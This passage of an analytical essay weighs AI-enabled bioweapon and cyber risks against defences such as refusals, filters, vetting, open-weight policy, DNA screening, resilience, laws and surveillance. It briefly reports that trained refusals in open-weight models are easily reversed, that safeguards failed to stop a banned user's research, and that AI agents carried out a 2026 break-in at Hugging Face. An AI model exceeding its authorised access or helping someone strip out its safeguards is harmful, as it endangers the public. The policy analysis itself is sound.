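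Each separate route to catastrophe also adds to the total risk. Every added detail makes a particular scenario less likely, but only one scenario has to happen. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 26 per cent. These examples use high odds to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and real steps may be far harder. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps much more with knowledge than with laboratory work, so the steps are probably linked, though less tightly than in the example.

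People who expect higher risks also note that AI has advanced faster than predicted. In 2025 it reached the virology score that most forecasters had expected after 2030. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* accepts that officials exaggerated the danger of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after 2001, but argues that AI and synthetic biology have changed the situation. It bases this partly on the fact that the alarm now comes from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. This is weak support, because those leaders also have products to sell and an interest in shaping regulation.

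Forecasters were too slow to expect AI to score highly on a test, and too quick to expect it to help beginners in a laboratory. Looking at only one of these errors would lead someone to raise or lower every estimate. A reasonable forecaster would expect models to keep improving faster than predicted, but would want direct evidence before assuming that attackers' success will improve at the same rate.

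### Which inputs drive the disagreement

Small disagreements about each input can explain the huge range of forecasts. Any estimate of the risk from a biological attack depends partly on how many people would try, what share of them would make a working pathogen, and how often its release would start a large epidemic. If one forecaster's figure for each of these is six times another's, their estimates differ by a factor of 216, even if neither believes anything absurd. That is slightly more than the gap between the cautious and the worried quarters of the panel questioned by Parry and colleagues.

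Research can narrow some of these gaps. A trial with newer models and trained biologists would show how much AI raises the share who succeed. It is harder to estimate how many people would try, because those with such plans hide them and most never act on them.

Estimates for the devastation of civilization also depend on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths is 12,000 times the 100,000 in the epidemic forecasts. If epidemics ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent for the smaller disaster implies about 1 in 4 million for the larger. If they are only about three times as rare, it implies about 1 in 37,000. Rees and Pinker agreed that pandemics are among the events whose extremes are unlikely but not astronomically so. They did not settle how unlikely, and past epidemics may not show it, because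 an attacker seeking the worst outcome would be trying to produce an exception to the pattern. Estimates of the largest disasters depend most on whether biology would permit that exception, which is also the question with the least evidence.

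## What can prevent it, and at what cost?

No single defence can stop every attack, but several imperfect ones together can stop most of them. If four independent defences each blocked half of all attempts, only about 6 per cent would get through. AI developers can refuse to help attackers, suppliers can refuse to provide materials, and well-prepared societies can limit the damage and recover quickly. Governments can require some of these measures by law. The most drastic proposals would have governments watch everyone closely enough to catch attackers in advance, which could protect people from terrorists but leave them with little protection from their own governments.

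### Refusal, filters and monitoring

A company that runs a model on its own computers has several chances to stop misuse. If the model doesn't refuse a dangerous question, a separate filter may still block the question or the answer. By monitoring an account over weeks, the company may notice a worrying project that no single question would reveal, and ban the user.

The evidence that these measures prevent serious harm is limited. In one biology case published by Anthropic, a filter blocked a request and the company banned the accounts, but the research continued. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that safeguards on AI, together with checks on DNA sales, would remove most of the extra risk of a man-made epidemic. But nobody had tested these measures against real attackers, and the experts' estimate covered only their combined effect.

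A model also often lacks the context to recognise misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They conclude that the main defences should lie elsewhere, such as in email filters. This argument is strong for fraud but weaker for weapons of mass destruction, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for a complete plan to make one.

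Filters also block legitimate users. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning an attack, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would block nine or ten dangerous questions a day, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. Many of the innocent ones would come from researchers who study infectious diseases, since their questions look most like an attacker's.

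### Access for vetted users

Developers can reduce this cost by checking who their users are. Anthropic offers Claude Fable to the public but reserves Claude Mythos for vetted users. OpenAI has limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

Vetting can also give defenders a head start on fixing flaws that attackers could otherwise use. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let about 50 partners use it to look for flaws in important software, and they found thousands, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*.

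But vetting favours large, well-known organisations. A small hospital or a university in a poor country may need the same protection but have more trouble proving that it deserves access. A vetted employee can still misuse the model, and a thief can use that employee's account.

Developers mostly decide for themselves when a model needs stronger safeguards, and many publish their plans in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

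Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had broken a promise. Several companies measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Standards could then fall across the industry, because once one company has released a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little risk. The grades cover only companies' written commitments, and their practice may be better or worse. One of the paper's co-authors had also helped to propose the scheme that the criteria follow.

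### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards stop working when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Trained refusal remains in the model, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that it is often easy to reverse.

Some open-weight models have weak safeguards from the start. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, helped with hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder.

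The danger depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI compares the two on hacking tasks. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists estimates of the gap in both hacking and general ability.

| Published | Source | Ability compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
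| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used few simulated networks. AISI's estimate for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch's later estimate gives little sign that it is still narrowing.

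The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can get similar models without restrictions. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden jump it saw in closed models in April 2026, so the wait could be longer.

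Restrictions on closed models do the most good when defenders use the delay to prepare. A delay of a few months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but too short to replace a power company's old control systems or build a vaccine factory.

### The case for openness

Open-weight models also have large benefits. AISI notes that an organisation can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and keep using it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the parameters. Open-weight models can also be very cheap, which would help underfunded public services as well as attackers. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

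Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a gang of extortionists can.

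Both points are plausible, because Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could start using a new model during an attack, and most hospitals do not. Openness helps defenders who can move quickly. Its benefits are less certain in biology, where a model might suggest a vaccine in an afternoon but people would still need months to test and manufacture it.

Keeping models closed also has a political drawback, because it leaves a few companies and governments in control of the best AI. But a developer could publish its weaker models and hold back those with dangerous abilities, or test a model thoroughly before publishing it. AISI thinks combining such measures could substantially reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. One developer's restraint also achieves little if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable model.

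### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence will usually have to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen each order against a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Many of the large ones have long done so voluntarily. Bostrom suggests going further and having a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

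AI has already forced suppliers to improve their checks. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed some of them. They warned suppliers and software makers before publishing and helped them improve the software. The improved version caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team worked entirely on computers, so the study didn't show that any of the designs would cause harm.

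This is encouraging because defenders found the weakness first and repaired much of it before the public knew. But a 3 per cent gap is large if one success could start an epidemic, and further repairs will be needed as new design tools appear.

Screening is a small burden on honest customers, mainly some paperwork and an occasional delay. But if companies with 90 per cent of the market screened their orders, they would stop far fewer than 90 per cent of determined attackers, who could look for a company that didn't. This is a strong argument for laws requiring every supplier to screen, in as many countries as possible.

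### Repairing software faster

Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that companies haven't yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Installing a fix can be slow because staff must check that it won't crash their systems, and often have to switch them off to install it. AI is reducing the time they have to do this. Mythos turned published fixes into working attacks within hours, and Epoch reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could do the same with fixes for the Firefox browser before users had received them.

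In the Firefox case, the fixed code was public before the update reached users. Developers of such software could release updates sooner, or keep security fixes private until the update is ready. Keeping fixes private would give attackers less time but make it harder for outsiders to check the code.

AI also weakens the usual way of reporting software flaws. A researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maker and waits up to 90 days before telling the public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security expert Himanshu Anand's objection that this practice assumes nobody else has found the flaw. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody else finds it, the chance is about 60 per cent over 90 days, but about 7 per cent over a week.

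Defenders could also let AI do the repairs. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible "self-healing network", in which an organisation's AI agents find and fix flaws in all the programs it uses, without waiting for the companies that sold them. This would save time, but an unofficial repair might conflict with the next official update or crash computers, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in July 2024. Testing each repair on a few computers first would catch many such errors, but would leave the others exposed a little longer.

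### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Some attacks will get past every other defence, so the damage also depends on how well people have prepared. For a pandemic, a simple formula shows how much protection they need. If each infected person would pass the disease to R others, an outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of those infections. That is half of them when R is 2, and three-quarters when R is 4. No single measure has to achieve this. If cleaner indoor air prevented 30 per cent of infections and masks prevented 30 per cent of the rest, together they would prevent 51 per cent, just enough to stop a disease with an R of 2.

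Clean air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, while a vaccine has to match the disease. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days. Until a vaccine is ready, essential workers would need enough protective equipment to keep food, water and electricity flowing.

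Backup systems do a similar job against cyberattacks. When NotPetya destroyed most of Maersk's network, the company rebuilt it using a single intact copy of important data, which survived on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. Companies can avoid relying on such luck by storing copies of their data where an intruder can't reach them. Power companies can keep spare transformers and train staff to work by hand. If such measures cut the time it takes to restore a service from days to hours, even frequent attacks would stop it for only a small part of the time.

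Preparation hardly restricts anyone. It also helps in natural epidemics, storms and accidents, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. But governments tend to neglect it between disasters, when spare equipment looks inefficient.

### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this kind of preparation into a general strategy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, although the "d" can also stand for "decentralized". People would speed up inventions that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack or control others, instead of slowing all technology down. His examples include better air filtering, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. He suggests that places such as mountainous Switzerland have often been freer because powerful neighbours found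 them hard to conquer.

The strategy is attractive because nobody has to decide which people or governments to trust. Air filters, for example, protect everyone and would not help a tyrant oppress people. But some defensive tools, such as models that find software flaws, can also be used for attacks. Some weapons may have no affordable defence, as has largely been true of nuclear missiles. Buterin partly accepts these limits. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous enough, to give people time to prepare.

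Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and that they make society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few companies' safeguards, a single leak could leave society exposed because it would have built no other defences.

This argument fits cybersecurity well, because defenders can repair software repeatedly and learn from small attacks. It is less convincing for a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone could learn from it. Restricting the most dangerous biological abilities for even a year could save many lives if governments spent that year improving screening and stockpiling equipment. Restriction and preparation conflict mainly when restrictions keep the best tools from defenders, or when politicians treat restrictions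 as a substitute for preparation.

### Laws against catastrophic misuse

By December 2026, lawmakers in Europe and three American states had passed laws that make the largest AI developers plan for catastrophic risks.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents |
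| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 72 hours, undergo outside audits |

The EU law lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

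New York opened its registration website for AI developers on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to "more than fifty people" or over $1 billion in property damage. Causes include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Every three months, developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal dangers from insiders that a test at release would miss.

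Illinois adds a yearly audit by someone other than the developer. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, and Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* adds that it protects employees who raise safety concerns. California is regulating the auditors first. It doesn't require audits, but a developer that is audited may reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

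These laws mostly make companies describe their precautions and report failures, so they are better at exposing careless developers than at stopping attackers. The penalties are also small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's strictest rules apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The public won't see the incident reports, because the law exempts them from public records rules. This secrecy may keep dangerous details from attackers and encourage companies to be frank, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the state responds well.

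A bigger gap concerns open-weight models. The New York law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, a seventeenth of the threshold. Newer models may be larger, but as methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power. A fixed threshold could therefore exempt a model that is only a few months behind the regulated ones in ability.

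### Who should write the rules?

The technology industry objects that companies will face different rules in every state. At a debate reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, warned that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most. The concern is fair for AI laws in general but weak for these, since their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. CCIA has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

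Congress may settle the matter. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes. A national minimum would let states respond quickly to new dangers by passing stricter rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he opposed a proposal to block state rules for that long.

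### Giving up some research

Bill Joy wanted scientists to stop developing technologies that were too dangerous. He knew that they would have to check whether their colleagues had stopped, and proposed that they adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report anyone who broke it.

Scientists have shown such restraint before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and they resumed most of the work under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. The pause succeeded partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and the heads of those laboratories knew one another.

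Restraint is harder to maintain when many groups can do the work. If 20 laboratories each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise to avoid an experiment, the chance that all 20 would keep it would be about 36 per cent. Governments can also cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme.

Relinquishment is most practical for narrow projects with great dangers and few benefits, such as making a pathogen more contagious merely to see whether it can be done. Giving up AI or biotechnology altogether would sacrifice medicines and other benefits on a vast scale, and would leave those who gave them up vulnerable to those who did not. A limited ban is also easier to check than a general one, because inspectors know what to look for.

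### Watching everyone

All of these defences aim at dangers that somebody has already imagined. Bostrom argues that general protection against black-ball inventions would require much stronger policing and global governance. If a single person could devastate civilization with ordinary materials, the police would have to stop every attempt before it succeeded. He thinks that would take constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention appeared.

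To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to computers. AI would look for suspicious activity and alert human officers, who could send help or the police. He presents this as an illustration, not a proposal to build such a system now, and says his analysis doesn't settle whether more surveillance would be good. But he argues that even people who distrust government would probably accept much more surveillance if nothing else could prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions.

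Surveillance would do little about governments that fear a first strike, since they would control it in their own countries. Bostrom wants better ways of settling international disputes to address that danger, and he urges states to build them while relations are fairly peaceful. Some of this needs no world government. States can agree to inspections, warn one another about accidents and limit particular weapons. Each stays free to leave an agreement if another abuses it, though this also makes such agreements less reliable in a crisis.

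The main objection is that a system able to stop every attacker could also stop every dissident. A ruler who controlled it could find opponents before they organised, and AI might let that ruler's regime last much longer than earlier tyrannies. Legal limits might not hold. In Mali, for example, the consultant who built a surveillance system with Claude's help had the warrant requirement removed from part of the software. If the system were worldwide, no free country would remain to offer refuge or put pressure on the regime.

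Whether the protection would be worth this danger depends on how likely each disaster is. One of the rougher calculations above gave a yearly risk of about 1 in 37,000 for an epidemic that reached Bostrom's threshold, or about 0.27 per cent over a century. Suppose universal surveillance removed this risk completely, and a lasting worldwide tyranny would be just as bad as the epidemic. The system would still do more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a tyranny by more than 0.27 percentage points over the same century. It's hard to believe anyone could build it that safely. But if someone discovered an easy way to destroy cities, the risk of devastation might rise to 50 per cent or more, and the same system could be the lesser evil.

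Bostrom's opponents can reasonably ask for evidence of such an invention before giving anyone this power. He would reply that the evidence might come too late. A partial answer is to prepare narrower controls in advance, such as the background checks and monitoring that he recommends for some laboratories. Independent courts could oversee these controls, and laws could make them expire unless a parliament renewed them. The type of data the authorities collect also matters, because a dictator could learn very little about who opposes him from a DNA supplier's records, but almost everything from recordings of everyone's conversations. Narrow controls can't protect against a danger that nobody has foreseen, so they won't satisfy people who think such dangers are likely.
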